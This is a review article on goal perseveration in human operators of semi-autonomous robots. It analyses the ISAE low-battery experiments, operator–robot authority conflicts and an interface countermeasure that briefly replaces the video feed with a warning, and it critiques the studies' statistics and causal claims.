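# Goal perseveration in human operators of semi-autonomous robots

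## What goal perseveration is, and how an operator and a robot come into conflict

Goal perseveration is the continued pursuit of a goal after the reason for pursuing it has gone. The word "perseveration" comes from neuropsychology, where it refers to a symptom of brain damage. Researchers in aviation and robotics have borrowed it to describe healthy, trained people, including operators of semi-autonomous robots, who carry on with a task when they ought to stop. A semi-autonomous robot carries out parts of a mission by itself and leaves other parts to an operator, who supervises it and can take manual control. Because they divide the work this way, the robot may already be acting on a change of plan while the operator is still following the old one.

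Dehais, Causse and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive conflict in human–automation interactions*, created such a situation with a real ground vehicle at ISAE, a French aerospace institute. The operator sat in a closed room with no view of the vehicle and followed it on a screen. The operator had to find a black metal target and read the message on each of its two sides, "OK" or "KO", which required bringing the camera within 1.5 metres. While the operator was steering the vehicle near the target, the experimenter triggered a low-battery event. A safety procedure then took over and sent the vehicle back to base by the shortest route, whether or not the operator had finished reading.

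The vehicle had two modes. In supervised mode it drove itself from waypoint to waypoint, and in manual mode the operator steered it with a joystick. Near the target, a message prompted the operator to take over. Moving the joystick in supervised mode gave the operator control, and letting go returned control to the vehicle. When the battery ran low, the vehicle switched from manual to supervised mode without the operator's consent. The screen showed the change in three ways: the battery icon turned orange above a "Low battery" message, the mode label flashed twice, and the mission display changed to "Back to base". The operators had learned and practised letting the vehicle return to base at once when this happened. But an operator who missed all three signs would see only that the vehicle left the target whenever they let go of the joystick.

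### Perseveration and its kinds

The usual definition goes back to Sandson and Albert (1984), who studied neurological illness. A person perseverates when they continue or repeat an action or strategy after its stimulus or goal has gone, so that it no longer fits the task. Sandson and Albert distinguished three kinds. In continuous perseveration, the person prolongs one movement without a break, as when a patient drawing a flower adds more and more petals. In recurrent perseveration, the person repeats an earlier response where it does not belong, such as a word they have already given in a memory test. Stuck-in-set perseveration is "the inappropriate maintenance of a current category or framework". *Multi-plasticities*, a chapter that reviews the concept, describes a patient who drew a human face and then gave human features to a drawing of a cat.

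Stuck-in-set perseveration is the kind that matters for operators. Someone steering a robot round a target makes new joystick corrections, which may be skilful, rather than repeating a movement, but keeps treating the task as a target-reading mission. Dehais, Hodgetts and colleagues, in *Momentary lapse of control*, also single out this kind for the field and connect it with executive functioning, the set of mental abilities that includes switching between strategies. Psychologists commonly test that ability by having people sort cards under a rule that changes without announcement, and a person stuck in set keeps sorting by the old rule.

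Borrowing the term requires some care because a patient with frontal lobe damage and a healthy operator under pressure may show the same behaviour from different causes. *Momentary lapse of control* proposes that both lie on one continuum, with stress, fatigue or an extreme workload temporarily impairing the healthy brain. The definition of perseveration does not depend on this hypothesis about causes.

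### Unaware and deliberate perseveration

Two operators can move a joystick in the same way for opposite reasons. In the low-battery experiment, the participants who kept pursuing the target said that the robot's behaviour had surprised them and that they had not noticed the battery warning or any other change on the screen. They showed unaware perseveration, meaning that they persisted because they did not know the goal no longer mattered.

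Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, describe a follow-up with 11 operators in which the interface briefly replaced the video picture with a message about the battery and the return to base. Two operators kept control anyway. They said they had understood the conflict but thought they had time to operate the robot before the battery ran flat. This is deliberate perseveration, in which the operator persists despite knowing what has changed. Their decision may have been reasonable, depending on how much charge was left, but it went against the procedure.

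How to help an operator depends on whether they have noticed the change. An operator who has not noticed it needs the information presented in a way they will notice. More information will do little for one who has, unless it changes their judgement about time, risk or the value of finishing.

Some cases fall between deliberate and unaware perseveration. *Momentary lapse of control* offers two explanations of why people persist. They may lose executive control and be unable to shift to a new strategy, or their attention may fail so that they never detect the change. The second is unaware perseveration. The first is not quite deliberate in the everyday sense, because someone can have the relevant facts and still never reconsider what to do. Dehais and colleagues cite an operating-theatre death in which a team could neither intubate nor ventilate a patient. The team kept trying to intubate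 for 35 minutes, although cutting an airway through the neck was a known solution. The team almost certainly knew these attempts were failing, but it is much harder to establish whether they considered the alternative and rejected it or never considered it at all.

### Terms that overlap with perseveration

Perseveration differs from habit, which also makes people repeat themselves. According to *Multi-plasticities*, habits form over long periods, are tied to particular cues, and may serve a person's goals. For example, an operator may habitually reach for the joystick whenever a video window opens. Perseveration usually lasts seconds or minutes, sometimes hours, needs no particular cue, and always works against the person's current goal, as when an operator on a mission keeps pursuing a target after the recall.

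The chapter's definition also requires the repetition to be unintentional, which fits operators less well. Applied strictly, this would exclude the two operators who thought they had time. The requirement that the behaviour conflict with one's present goal is also a problem, because an unaware operator's steering serves the only goal that operator knows about. Human-factors researchers avoid this, mostly without saying so, by measuring behaviour against what the mission now requires. This works in an experiment, where everyone has had the same briefing. It works less well in the field, where the operator may know something about the mission that the procedure's designers did not.

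Attentional tunneling is a state in which a person focuses on one display or task for so long that they miss important information elsewhere. It often accompanies perseveration, but researchers disagree about which comes first. Tessier and Dehais describe tunneling as setting in once a person is perseverating, whereas *Momentary lapse of control* treats failures of attention as one cause of perseveration. Either can also occur without the other. A surgeon absorbed in the right task may be tunneling without perseverating, and the two operators who had understood the battery message were perseverating even though they knew the crucial fact.

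Cognitive lockup means finishing the current task before turning to a more urgent one, even though the current task may still be worth doing. The low-battery case is close to this, because reading the target would still have been of some use if the robot had had power to spare. Plan continuation error is the aviation term for keeping to a plan that changed conditions have made unsafe, such as continuing an approach to land in worsening weather. The term doesn't specify a cause, so it covers crews who missed the change as well as crews who saw it and continued anyway.

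### Conflict as a blocked goal

None of these terms explains why the operator and the robot would work against each other. Dehais and colleagues approach that question through the concept of conflict, which they prefer to human error. An error has to violate a norm, and norms in real operations are often vague, whereas a conflict can exist without any procedure. Operators also adapt procedures, sometimes for the better, and experts make mistakes all the time and fix most of them.

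*Conflict Ontology* (Castelfranchi, 2000) defined conflict in terms of goals and applied the notion both within a single mind and between agents. The ISAE group adopted a version of this definition, in which a conflict exists when an agent, or a group of agents, cannot reach a goal that matters. The goal may matter for safety or because of time or financial pressure. The obstacle may be another agent's action, bad weather, inconsistent cues on a display, limited physical or mental resources, or a poor understanding of how the system works.

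In the low-battery case, the operator and the robot obstruct each other. The vehicle gets no nearer to base while the operator steers it around the target, and the camera cannot stay within reading distance while the vehicle drives to base. This conflict can exist without the operator knowing about it. In *The cognition of conflict*, Castelfranchi (2015) asks whether there are objective conflicts of which the agents are unaware, and this looks like one, or nearly one. The operator can tell that something is interfering with the task but thinks the robot is misbehaving.

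Aviation psychologists call that experience automation surprise, in which the automation does something its user did not expect and cannot explain. Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais (2014), in *Petri net-based modelling of human–automation conflicts in aviation*, traced such surprises to changes of autopilot mode that the pilot is unaware of. A change is hidden if the system does not signal it, and unseen if the pilot misses the signal. They modelled this with a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states. One token represents the autopilot's actual mode, and another represents the mode the pilot has reason to believe it is in. When the pilot changes the mode, both tokens move. When the autopilot changes it without the pilot's knowledge, only the first token moves. Any later step that requires the tokens to match is then dead, meaning that it cannot occur. An analyst can look for dead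 steps to find likely conflicts without guessing at the pilot's thoughts. The low-battery event is an unseen change, because the vehicle went from manual to supervised while the operator's token stayed on manual.

Pizziol and colleagues then put ten pilots in a simulator whose autopilot contained three of these traps. Eight pilots never noticed the first, which led to a potential collision with another aircraft. All ten noticed the third, but only one reported understanding what the autopilot had done. An operator may therefore be only partly aware of a change, noticing that the machine has changed course but not that its goal has changed too.

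In *Automation surprise*, De Boer and Hurts surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and found that each had about three such surprises a year, rarely with serious consequences. A surprise can become a struggle only if the person is also able to keep acting against the machine, which depends on how authority is divided between them.

### Authority over a shared resource

Designers of autonomous systems, Tessier and Dehais complain, tend to treat the human operator as an infallible fallback. Their own analysis puts human and machine on the same footing, as two agents with rights over a shared resource, here the robot's navigation. Agent X has authority over a resource with respect to agent Y if X can control it to Y's detriment. Authority comes in three grades, from weakest to strongest:

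- Access: X can use the resource to achieve a goal.
- Pre-emptability: X can use the resource as soon as X needs it, taking it from Y if Y is already in control.
- Control guarantee: once X has control, Y cannot take it away by pre-emption.

If X obtains a control guarantee, Y loses pre-emptability, and X can keep Y from using the resource even when X isn't using it. The agents are equals in two arrangements. In the first, which Tessier and Dehais call cooperation, both have only access, so each must wait for the other to release the resource. In the second, both have pre-emptability. Tessier and Dehais call this competition and assign the low-battery case to it.

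1. The operator is steering near the target when the battery runs low. The safety procedure takes over navigation.
2. The vehicle heads for base and the target slips out of reach. The operator still has pre-emptability, so a push on the joystick takes navigation back.
3. The vehicle is now no closer to base and the battery is still low. The condition that triggered the procedure still holds, and so does the procedure's right to the resource. It takes navigation again at the next opportunity.
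4. The operator is back at step 2.

Each takeover changes who holds the resource, but both agents keep the same rights and neither achieves its goal. Both therefore can take over again and still have reason to, and the rules don't end the exchange. It continues until one side reaches or drops its goal, somebody changes the rules, or the battery dies. The ISAE vehicle used a slightly milder version of this scheme, in which the software waited for the operator to release the joystick after the initial takeover. This favoured persistent operators, because one who never let go could keep the vehicle from going home.

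The same loop has appeared in systems built for different purposes. In *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019) gave 12 people a search task with a real robot that either the operator or a software switcher could move between manual and autonomous driving. The switcher compared the robot's motion with an ideal path and intervened when performance seemed to drop. When some operators left the path to get a better look at a hazard sign, the switcher classified this as poor driving and turned on autonomy. The operators had not finished looking, so they took control back. Mode changes averaged about 15 a run, compared with 9 when only the operator could switch. A built-in delay of a couple of seconds between the software's interventions did not prevent these conflicts over control.

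Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, call this a conflict for control, a cycle in which each side overrides the other's commands. In a simulated disaster site, 13 participants had about 10 such conflicts per run with the earlier type of switcher. A new version that estimated where the operator meant to go and whether the operator was facing the screen reduced the number to about 5, and average collisions fell from 1.23 to 0.23. Because the new version added both kinds of information at once, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

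Those operators were not perseverating. Reading a hazard sign was sensible, and the software should not have interrupted. An authority conflict shows that two goals are incompatible, but not which should take priority.

One way to resolve the conflict is to give the human and the robot unequal rights to take control. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model a human who can override the robot, while the robot regains control only if both agree. They also work out when attempting an override lowers the expected cost. Let V<sub>A</sub> be the expected future cost with the robot in control, V<sub>H</sub> the expected future cost with the human in control, h the cost of taking over, and p the probability that the human actually exercises the override. The expected cost of attempting a takeover is h + pV<sub>H</sub> + (1 − p)V<sub>A</sub>,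 which is less than V<sub>A</sub> only when V<sub>A</sub> − V<sub>H</sub> is greater than h/p. At p = 0.5, human control must reduce the expected future cost by more than twice the cost of taking over.

This removes the endless exchange, since a human in control effectively has a control guarantee. But it would not have brought the low-battery vehicle home, because an operator who had missed the warning would never have agreed to the handover. The model also assumes that the human and the robot are minimising the same cost function, and this assumption fails when one of them is working from outdated information about the mission.

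### The vicious circle

Tessier and Dehais link these elements in a loop. An unexpected change in the plan produces an authority conflict. The operator devotes most of their attention to resolving it, and focuses on the display that seems to matter. They miss alarms and status changes elsewhere, so they misunderstand the situation. The machine's next move is then unexpected too, and the loop begins again. In the low-battery case, the robot pulls away, and the operator concentrates harder on the video to hold it near the target, without looking at the battery icon that would explain why it is leaving. The operator would probably also miss a further alarm in another corner of the screen.

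The link from conflict to tunneling is the weakest. Operators had to watch the video closely to read the target, even before there was any conflict. Tessier and Dehais plot an index of tunneling, computed from gaze and heart rate, for two operators, one who never understood the conflict and one who did. For both, the index had already risen to its high level during manual steering, before the battery event. The task itself seems to have narrowed their attention before the conflict began.

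## The low-battery experiment: operators who kept pursuing the target

Dehais and colleagues designed the low-battery mission to test their prediction that a conflict with the robot would stress operators and fix their attention on the target, so that they would miss the battery warnings and not understand why the robot was leaving. They conclude in their abstract that the results "clearly show that the occurrence of the conflict leads to perseveration behavior". Most of the operators did persist with a goal that no longer mattered, but the experiment gives much weaker evidence that the conflict caused this.

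### The operators, their training and the mission

The 13 operators were ISAE staff with a mean age of about 28, and all had operated robots before. They spent 20 minutes learning to drive the vehicle in both modes using its video feed. The researchers told them that any of four hazards might occur: a low battery, a communication breakdown, a loss of GPS or a failed ultrasound sensor. For each hazard, the operators learned what would appear on the screen, how the robot would behave and what they should do. Every operator practised detecting and handling each hazard once, and the researchers then checked that the operators understood the procedures.

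The operators therefore knew what a low battery meant and that they should let the robot go home. If they went wrong, they probably didn't know the battery had run low. One rehearsal may still not have been enough. A person practising a low-battery drill probably knows that the drill is about the battery, but on the mission the battery ran low without notice in the middle of a difficult task.

The mission lasted about four minutes and had four segments, always in the same order:

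1. Reach the area: the robot drove itself to the place where it would search.
2. Scan for the target: the robot looked for the target, still driving itself.
3. Identify the target: the operator took over to read both sides of the target, a panel one metre long and 80 centimetres high.
4. Battery failure: the battery ran low, and the robot began trying to return to base.

The operators had 50 seconds to detect the failure. The mode label flashed only briefly, but the other signs stayed on the screen. All three signs were silent and appeared outside the video picture. An operator who watched only the video would miss all of them, so having three signs gave less protection than it might seem.

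The other three hazards never occurred. The researchers had included them to make the scenario more complex and to keep the operators from expecting the battery event in particular.

### What the operators did and what they looked at

Nine of the 13 operators kept trying to read the target and repeatedly took back control to do so. They reported surprise and said they had noticed no change on the screen. The other four said they had noticed the failure quickly and decided to let the robot go. No operator reported noticing the failure and carrying on anyway, so by their own account, every case of persistence in this experiment was unaware perseveration.

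The operators gave these accounts afterward, and people who have broken a clear rule have a motive to say they never saw the warning. The eye tracker provides a check on this. During the battery-failure segment, none of the nine looked at the battery display, while each of the four looked at it at least once. If looking at the display were unrelated to giving up the target, the chance that the same four people would do both would be 1 in 715, because there are 715 ways to pick four people out of 13. Tessier and Dehais add that the nine had not seen the mode label or the "Back to base" display either.

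Gaze is an imperfect guide to awareness, because people can notice a flashing label from the corner of the eye or look straight at it without taking it in. But an operator who had noticed the warning would have known that the robot was going home, and would have had little reason to be surprised when it left. Together, the operators' behaviour, gaze records and own reports make a fairly strong case that they were unaware of the warning.

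*Ocular metrics for detecting attentional tunnelling* (Regis, Dehais and colleagues, 2012) describes one operator's eye movements on the same mission. After the message to take over, the operator looked around the screen for some time before starting to steer. Once the operator began reading, the gaze settled into long fixations (periods when the eyes rest on one spot). The alarms did not visibly change this pattern. The operator was still trying to identify the target when the recording ended, by which time the robot had run out of battery.

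Nine out of 13 is 69%, but the sample is too small to show precisely how common the behaviour is. An exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 91%, so most operators might notice the failure, or nearly all might miss it. The interval also assumes that the 13 were a random sample of robot operators, but they were volunteers from one institute who had answered a local advertisement.

Dehais and colleagues warn that some of the perseveration may have occurred by chance, because a sample of 13 carries a high risk of false positives. That warning applies more to the comparisons between groups than to the basic finding that nine trained people kept a robot from going home after its battery had run low. Those nine cases would stand with a larger sample, although the estimate of how often this happens would change.

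The paper treats persistence as a yes-or-no outcome and does not report how many times each operator took back control, or for how long. The robot moved off only when the joystick was free, so an operator who held the joystick down throughout would have felt no resistance, while one who let go every few seconds would have felt it repeatedly. If conflict causes perseveration, the second operator should have been more stubborn, and a record of joystick movements could have tested this.

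### Heart rate and gaze in the two groups

The researchers recorded each operator's heart rate during three minutes of rest and subtracted that baseline from the heart rate in each segment. To analyse where operators looked, they marked eight regions of the screen, called areas of interest, including the video and the battery display, and counted everything else as a ninth. The two groups' averages were far apart in the battery-failure segment.

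| Measure | Nine who persisted | Four who let go |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 16.77 | 3.21 |
| Share of fixation time spent on the video | 95.43% | 82.10% |
| Areas of interest looked at, out of nine | 3.11 | 7.75 |

Over 50 seconds, operators who kept pursuing the target would have spent a little over two seconds looking away from the video, compared with about nine seconds for those who gave up the pursuit. Nine seconds was evidently enough to look over most of the screen.

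The differences in the table may reflect what the two groups were doing, and not only that one was tense and narrowly focused while the other was calm and alert. The nine were still steering a robot that kept driving away from them, while the four had put the joystick down and were watching the robot return home by itself. Giving up a hard manual task would slow anybody's heart and leave their eyes freer to wander.

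Tessier and Dehais plot the tunneling index for the operator who understood the conflict. The index stayed high throughout the conflict, then dropped to medium about five seconds after the conflict ended and to low about five seconds after that. In this operator, at least, attention widened after control had gone back to the robot. One recording cannot show whether this was true of the whole group, but it shows why an average over the entire segment is hard to interpret. The same average could come from an operator who gave up control because they had looked around, or from one who looked around only after giving up control.

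Since the researchers formed the groups by outcome, they could not make them alike in other respects. The four who did not persist were also too few for statistical tests, so Dehais and colleagues tested only the nine who did, comparing each person's four segments. They used Friedman's test, which ranks the segments for each person and checks whether the rankings agree across people. With nine people and four segments, the statistic has a maximum of 27, which means that everyone's segments rank in the same order. It was 18.33 for heart rate, 19.13 for the number of areas looked at, 21.13 for the rate at which the eyes moved between areas, and 23.53 for the share of time spent looking at the video. The nine therefore changed in much the same way as the mission went on.

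The agreement between these measures does not show why they changed. Time on the video had been rising since the first segment, well before any conflict, and heart rate was already higher in the identification segment than in the two segments before it. Both rose again after the battery event, but that event always came last, so the effect of the conflict cannot be separated from the effect of another minute of steering. The experiment had no run in which the operator kept inspecting the target with a healthy battery, which would have shown how much of the final rise came from the conflict.

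The researchers attribute the narrowing of attention to stress. They argue that the task placed no greater demand on central vision after the battery event than before it, so stress is the likelier cause. But they did not measure that demand, and it is presumably harder to hold a camera on a target when the vehicle carrying it keeps moving away.

A second comparison would test the claim that conflict leads to perseveration. The same warnings would appear, but the robot would stay put until the operator sent it home. If two-thirds of operators still missed the warnings and kept reading the target, this would suggest that the conflict resulted from their persistence, or accompanied it, rather than causing it. The experiment does not rule out either possibility.

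### Signs of a difference before the failure

Perhaps the most interesting difference between the groups appeared before the battery failure. The four operators who later abandoned the target had lower heart rates in the second and third segments. They spent less time looking at the video and looked at more areas in each of the first three segments, and they moved their eyes between areas more often in the first two. Dehais and colleagues report these differences in ten of the 12 possible comparisons before the failure (four measures in each of three segments).

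These ten are not independent evidence, since a person who stares at the video will score low on the other gaze measures. But in the first two segments the robot was driving itself and both groups had the same job, so the comparison there is not between people who were steering and people who had stopped. The differences in those segments suggest that the operators who noticed the failure may have seen the orange battery icon because they habitually check the whole screen, while the others look mainly at the video. The researchers cite a similar result from aviation by Thomas and Wickens (2004), who found that participants who scanned more displays, and scanned them more often, were better at detecting abnormal events.

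The nine were already looking at less of the screen than the four while the robot drove itself to the search area, which also suggests that something besides the conflict was narrowing their attention.

The finding is preliminary. It comes from four people, without a statistical test, and the researchers looked for early differences after they knew who had noticed the failure. In a group this small, one or two people who scan unusually often could produce the whole pattern. To test whether scanning predicts noticing, researchers would have to classify a new group of operators by their gaze in the early segments and record a prediction for each one before triggering the failure.

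### Whether commitment kept the operators at the target

Dehais and colleagues' first explanation is goal commitment, which means being bound to a chosen goal and reluctant to reconsider it. They assume that a conflict ends only when somebody revises or drops a goal. They also cite classical theories from social psychology, including Festinger's work on cognitive dissonance and Milgram's on obedience, which hold that people find a goal harder to drop the more strongly and the longer they have been committed to it. They reason that because identifying the target was crucial to the mission, the operators may have been strongly committed to it "whatever the state of the robot".

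The experiment did not test this explanation. Every operator had the same target and the same instructions, so the importance of the goal never varied. Nobody measured how committed the operators were, either by asking them or by seeing what they would give up to finish. The experiment also provides little evidence on the part of the theory about duration, because the mission took about four minutes and the operator controlled the robot for only part of it.

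Measuring commitment would not have resolved a deeper problem with this explanation. The theory explains why people find it hard to abandon a goal when they have reason to, but the nine who persisted had no such reason, as far as they knew. They had been told to read both sides of a target, had read at most part of it, and could not tell why the robot was driving off. Someone with no emotional attachment to the target who had missed the same three signs would also have steered back to it.

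It helps to split the probability of persisting into two routes, one through missing the failure and one through noticing it:

P(persist) = P(miss) × P(persist | miss) + P(notice) × P(persist | notice)

The classical form of the commitment theory concerns the chance that a person persists after noticing that circumstances have changed. In this experiment, all nine operators who missed the failure persisted, and none of the four who noticed it did. This form of the theory therefore doesn't explain the persistence, because the operators who persisted didn't know their goal had become unachievable.

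Four people are too few to show that commitment has no effect. The exact 95% interval for none out of four extends to about 60%, so this result could occur even if more than half of operators who notice a low battery would carry on. The two operators in the follow-up experiment who knowingly kept control persisted through the second route, but their reason was an estimate about the battery, which may or may not hide an attachment to the goal.

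The commitment explanation could still hold if commitment acts at an earlier stage. Perhaps operators who care a great deal about the target look at the video more and therefore miss the warnings. Commitment would then raise P(miss) without affecting what people do with information they have received. In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais and colleagues describe a roughly similar mechanism. Interference with an activity produces a feeling of loss, which raises arousal, which in turn focuses attention on completing the task, to the exclusion of alternatives.

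This hypothesis is reasonable, but the demands of the task are a strong alternative explanation. Operators had to watch the video closely to do the task, no matter how little they cared about the result. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would need to keep the steering equally difficult while changing how much the target mattered, and then count how many operators noticed the battery.

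A later drone experiment shows that such a change is at least practical. In *Predicting Human Operator's Decisions Based on Prospect Theory*, De Souza, Chanel and colleagues (2020) gave 20 graduate students a simulated mission with three drones. Everyone used the same interface, but some participants believed they were delivering first-aid kits to people trapped by an earthquake, and others believed they were collecting rocks on Mars. When a drone found something, the participant had ten seconds to decide whether to release a kit or collect a rock, given a stated chance of success, such as a 60% chance that a kit would be useful. The researchers concluded that emotional commitment affected the decisions, so changing the story alone can alter what operators choose. However, the experiment does not show whether a more important goal makes people less likely to notice a warning, because participants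 could see the odds and no robot was trying to leave.

Unawareness doesn't fully explain why none of the nine looked at the battery display, and commitment might also help to explain it. The operators knew something was wrong because the robot kept driving away. They had also learned how it would behave under each of the four hazards, and only a low battery would send it back to base by itself. A communication breakdown froze the screen, a GPS loss switched the robot to manual control, and an ultrasound failure left the operator to help it round obstacles. The robot's departure was therefore a fourth clue to the low battery, and it was visible in the video picture.

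A strongly committed operator might fight to hold the target when an uncommitted one would stop and ask what was going on. Workload could produce the same behaviour, since operators must look away from a moving robot to check the rest of the screen. Or the operators may have drawn a sensible but wrong conclusion, for example that the robot had resumed scanning for the target, as it had done a minute or two earlier. Asking the operators what they thought the robot was doing would have helped to separate these possibilities, but the published account records only that they were surprised and did not understand.

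### The first-failure explanation

The second explanation that Dehais and colleagues consider is the "first failure" effect, which they take from a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey. Operators with competing goals often don't notice when automation fails for the first time. The researchers point out that the robot was working as intended when it returned to base on a low battery. Its behaviour would still have looked like a malfunction to an operator who had missed the warning.

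This explanation fits the results better than commitment does because it concerns what people fail to notice. It also fits the mission, since the robot had worked perfectly for two segments, so operators had little reason to keep checking the battery.

Some features of the experiment fit this explanation less well. Operators usually miss a first failure because they have come to rely on a machine that has worked well for some time, but here the robot had been driving itself for only a couple of minutes. The operator had also taken over the steering by the time the battery ran low, so there was no autonomous driving to rely on or monitor. Each operator had also dealt with a low battery once in training, so the event was not entirely new.

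A single event cannot show whether it mattered that this was the operators' first low battery. A second mission with another low battery would have helped. If novelty was the problem, most of the nine should have caught the failure the second time. If the problem was watching the video and the battery at once, many would have missed it again, although a person who has just lost a robot to a flat battery will probably look at the battery icon more often. If the cause was commitment in its classical form, operators would have noticed the warning and still carried on.

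The first-failure effect also describes when people miss things more than how they miss them. In their later review, Dehais and colleagues place the experiment among cases of two well-studied perceptual failures: change blindness, which is failing to see that something already in view has changed, and inattentional blindness, which is failing to see something new appear. Both could have occurred in the low-battery event, since the icon changed colour and a "Low battery" message appeared beneath it. According to the review, these failures often happen when the visual task is demanding, and they affect radiologists, police officers and drivers as well as operators of unmanned vehicles.

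Under that classification, the nine operators failed to see something, which is what the evidence supports. This also makes the result less specific to robots, because anyone doing close visual work could miss an important message that appears to one side, even when no machine is competing with them for control. The robot added a visible consequence by acting on the information the operator had missed.

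### The replication that did not follow

Dehais and colleagues knew that testing 13 people on one kind of event gave them limited evidence. Outdoor trials with a real vehicle needed many technicians and engineers, as well as specialised participants who had little time. They therefore planned to repeat the experiment indoors with smaller robots, more participants and a wider range of conflicts. They needed new conflicts because none of the other three hazards in the original scenario could create one between the operator and the robot. No report of the indoor experiment seems to have appeared.

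Other publications from the group can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. Regis and colleagues report that eight of 12 operators without special assistance showed attentional tunneling on the same mission, but these were probably nearly all the same people, so the result is not independent confirmation. De Souza, Chanel and Dehais (2015), in *MOMDP-based target search mission taking into account the human operator's cognitive state*, used data from previous experiments to design a planning model for a robot that can only partly observe its operator's mental state. The model may help in deciding what a robot should do when its operator stops responding to events, but the paper adds no new observations of people who persist.

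Given what the nine operators knew, going back to the target was reasonable, but later writers have sometimes overstated the result. In their 2020 drone paper, de Souza and colleagues cite it as evidence that badly designed interfaces and a poor division of authority can lead operators to "persist in irrational decision making". Criticism of the interface may well be fair, since it put every warning outside the one picture the operator had to watch, but the charge of irrationality is harder to defend.

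## Tests of a remedy: removing the picture the operator is watching

Every warning in the low-battery mission appeared outside the video, and the operators who missed the warnings looked at little except the video. Dehais, Causse and Tremblay (2011), in *Mitigation of Conflicts with Automation*, see a paradox for interface designers, since an alarm cannot help someone who pays no attention to it. They used what they call a cognitive countermeasure, which briefly replaces the information an operator is fixed on, in this case the video, with a message.

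The reasoning for removing the video starts from Posner and Dehaene's 1994 theory, which divides attention among three brain networks. One keeps a person alert, one handles planning and decisions, and one orients attention. To reorient, a person has to disengage from what they are looking at, shift to another place and engage with what is there. An ordinary alarm adds something new to engage with but leaves the old object in place, so it fails if the person cannot disengage. Removing the video is meant to make them disengage by taking away what they are looking at.

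This remedy is based on the assumption that the operators had trouble shifting their attention away from the video. They might instead have missed the warnings because these were small, silent and far from where they were looking. In that case, putting the warning on top of the video would be enough.

### The test with the ground robot

Dehais, Causse and Tremblay used the ISAE vehicle and its four-minute mission. They randomly divided 23 people from ISAE and ONERA, the French aerospace research agency, into a control group of 12 and a treated group of 11. The controls had the ordinary interface. The treated operators had the same three warnings and also the countermeasure, which started at the moment the battery ran low:

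1. The video disappeared for one second.
2. An explanation of the robot's behaviour took its place for three seconds. Tessier and Dehais give the wording as "Battery failure, robot returning to base".
3. The video came back, with the explanation laid over it for three more seconds.
4. The explanation disappeared.

The robot stood still while this was going on.

Eight of the 12 controls kept trying to read the target, and all eight said they had not noticed the low battery or any other change on the screen. The other four noticed quickly and let the robot return. In the treated group, all 11 noticed the failure and understood what the robot was doing, and ten let it return. The eleventh believed the battery had enough power left and kept working on the target for 50 seconds, until the experiment ended.

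The result suggests that most operators do not keep pursuing a goal they know they cannot reach. Across both groups, only one of the 15 people who knew about the battery carried on. If attachment to the target had kept operators going, telling them about the battery should have made much less difference. However, the sample is too small to rule out a sizeable minority who would persist deliberately, since the exact 95% confidence interval for one in 15 extends to 32%.

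In *Momentary lapse of control*, Dehais and colleagues expect that operators who consciously decide to continue will probably ignore any countermeasure. That may be too pessimistic about this operator, who had made a judgement about the remaining charge. The message announced a battery failure but didn't show how much charge was left or how much was needed to get home. Those two numbers might have changed the operator's mind, or shown that the operator was right.

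### Heart rate and gaze

The groups had similar heart rates and gaze patterns until the battery failed, then diverged sharply. The table compares their averages during the failure with those of the four operators in the 13-person experiment who let the robot go without help.

| Measure during the battery failure | 12 controls | 11 treated operators | Four who let go without help |
|---|---|---|---|
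| Heart rate above resting level (beats per minute) | 11.48 | 1.55 | 3.21 |
| Share of time spent on the video | 91.13% | 60.05% | 82.10% |
| Areas of interest looked at, out of nine | 4.66 | 7.81 | 7.75 |

Compared with the previous segment, the control group moved their eyes between areas about a third less often, while the treated group did so more than four times as often.

Dehais and colleagues interpret the lower heart rate as a possible sign of reduced stress, and the wider gaze as evidence that the countermeasure loosened the operators' focus. But 10 of the 11 treated operators had stopped steering, which confounds this comparison as it did the earlier one. In heart rate and areas looked at, the treated operators closely resemble the four who gave up the target unaided. Both measures probably reflect giving up the task, whether or not the countermeasure prompted it.

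Time spent looking at the video is the exception, at 60% for treated operators and 82% for untreated ones. The video was missing for only four of the 50 seconds (8%), so its absence cannot explain the whole gap. The treated operators may have given up the goal sooner and had more time to look around.

The researchers also recorded each treated operator's first saccade (a quick jump of the eyes) after the video vanished. Within the one blank second, nine of the 11 looked somewhere else: five at the battery display, three at the panel naming the current mission segment and one at the map. This is the best evidence that removing the video has an effect by itself, because the explanation had not yet appeared. In the experiment with 13 people, none of the nine who persisted looked at the battery display in 50 seconds.

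Removing the video may not have directed operators to the battery specifically. Most of what remained on the screen was information about the robot, so almost any glance would have landed on something useful. The warnings also came on at the same instant the video disappeared, and it is hard to say how much the removal added without knowing how many control participants looked away in that first second. The two operators who did not look away were looking at the place where the explanation was about to appear.

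### Three changes at once

The treated operators lost the video, received an explanation in the centre of their vision, and had a robot that stood still. Any of these changes could have produced most of the benefit. The explanation gave them the information the control group had missed, and it appeared where they were already looking. They also had time to read it because they had nothing to steer. Removing the video may therefore have been essential or added little.

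The simplest alternative to the countermeasure is to show the same explanation over the live video. A fair test would compare this overlay with the full countermeasure, and would stop the robot in both conditions or in neither. A third group could see the video disappear and return without any explanation. If the overlay worked as well as the full countermeasure, designers would have no reason to hide the video from the operator.

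The countermeasure came at the same time as the battery failure, before the robot had tried to leave or anyone had taken back control, so no treated operator had yet begun to persevere. The experiment therefore shows that an immediate explanation can prevent perseveration, but an operator who has already been resisting the robot for half a minute may be less likely to respond.

### Ten operators or nine

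Tessier and Dehais describe what appears to be the same treated group, but report that nine of the 11 gave up control and two knowingly kept it. The 2011 paper gives these figures as ten and one. Neither publication mentions the difference.

A footnote to the 2011 paper may explain the discrepancy, though this is a guess. The treated group originally had 12 members, and the researchers dropped one because of a problem with the eye tracker. If ten of the 12 gave up control, leaving out one of the two who did not gives the 2011 figures, and leaving out one of the ten gives the other version. The researchers may also have classified one hesitant operator differently in the two publications.

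Fisher's exact test shows how much the discrepancy matters. It gives the probability of a split at least as unlikely as the observed one, assuming the treatment had no effect and people were assigned to groups by chance. With eight persisters among the controls and one among the treated, there are 817,190 ways to choose which nine of the 23 people persist. Of these, 7,700 give a split at least as unlikely, so the two-sided p is about 0.009. With two treated persisters, the count is 41,272 out of 1,144,066, and p is about 0.036.

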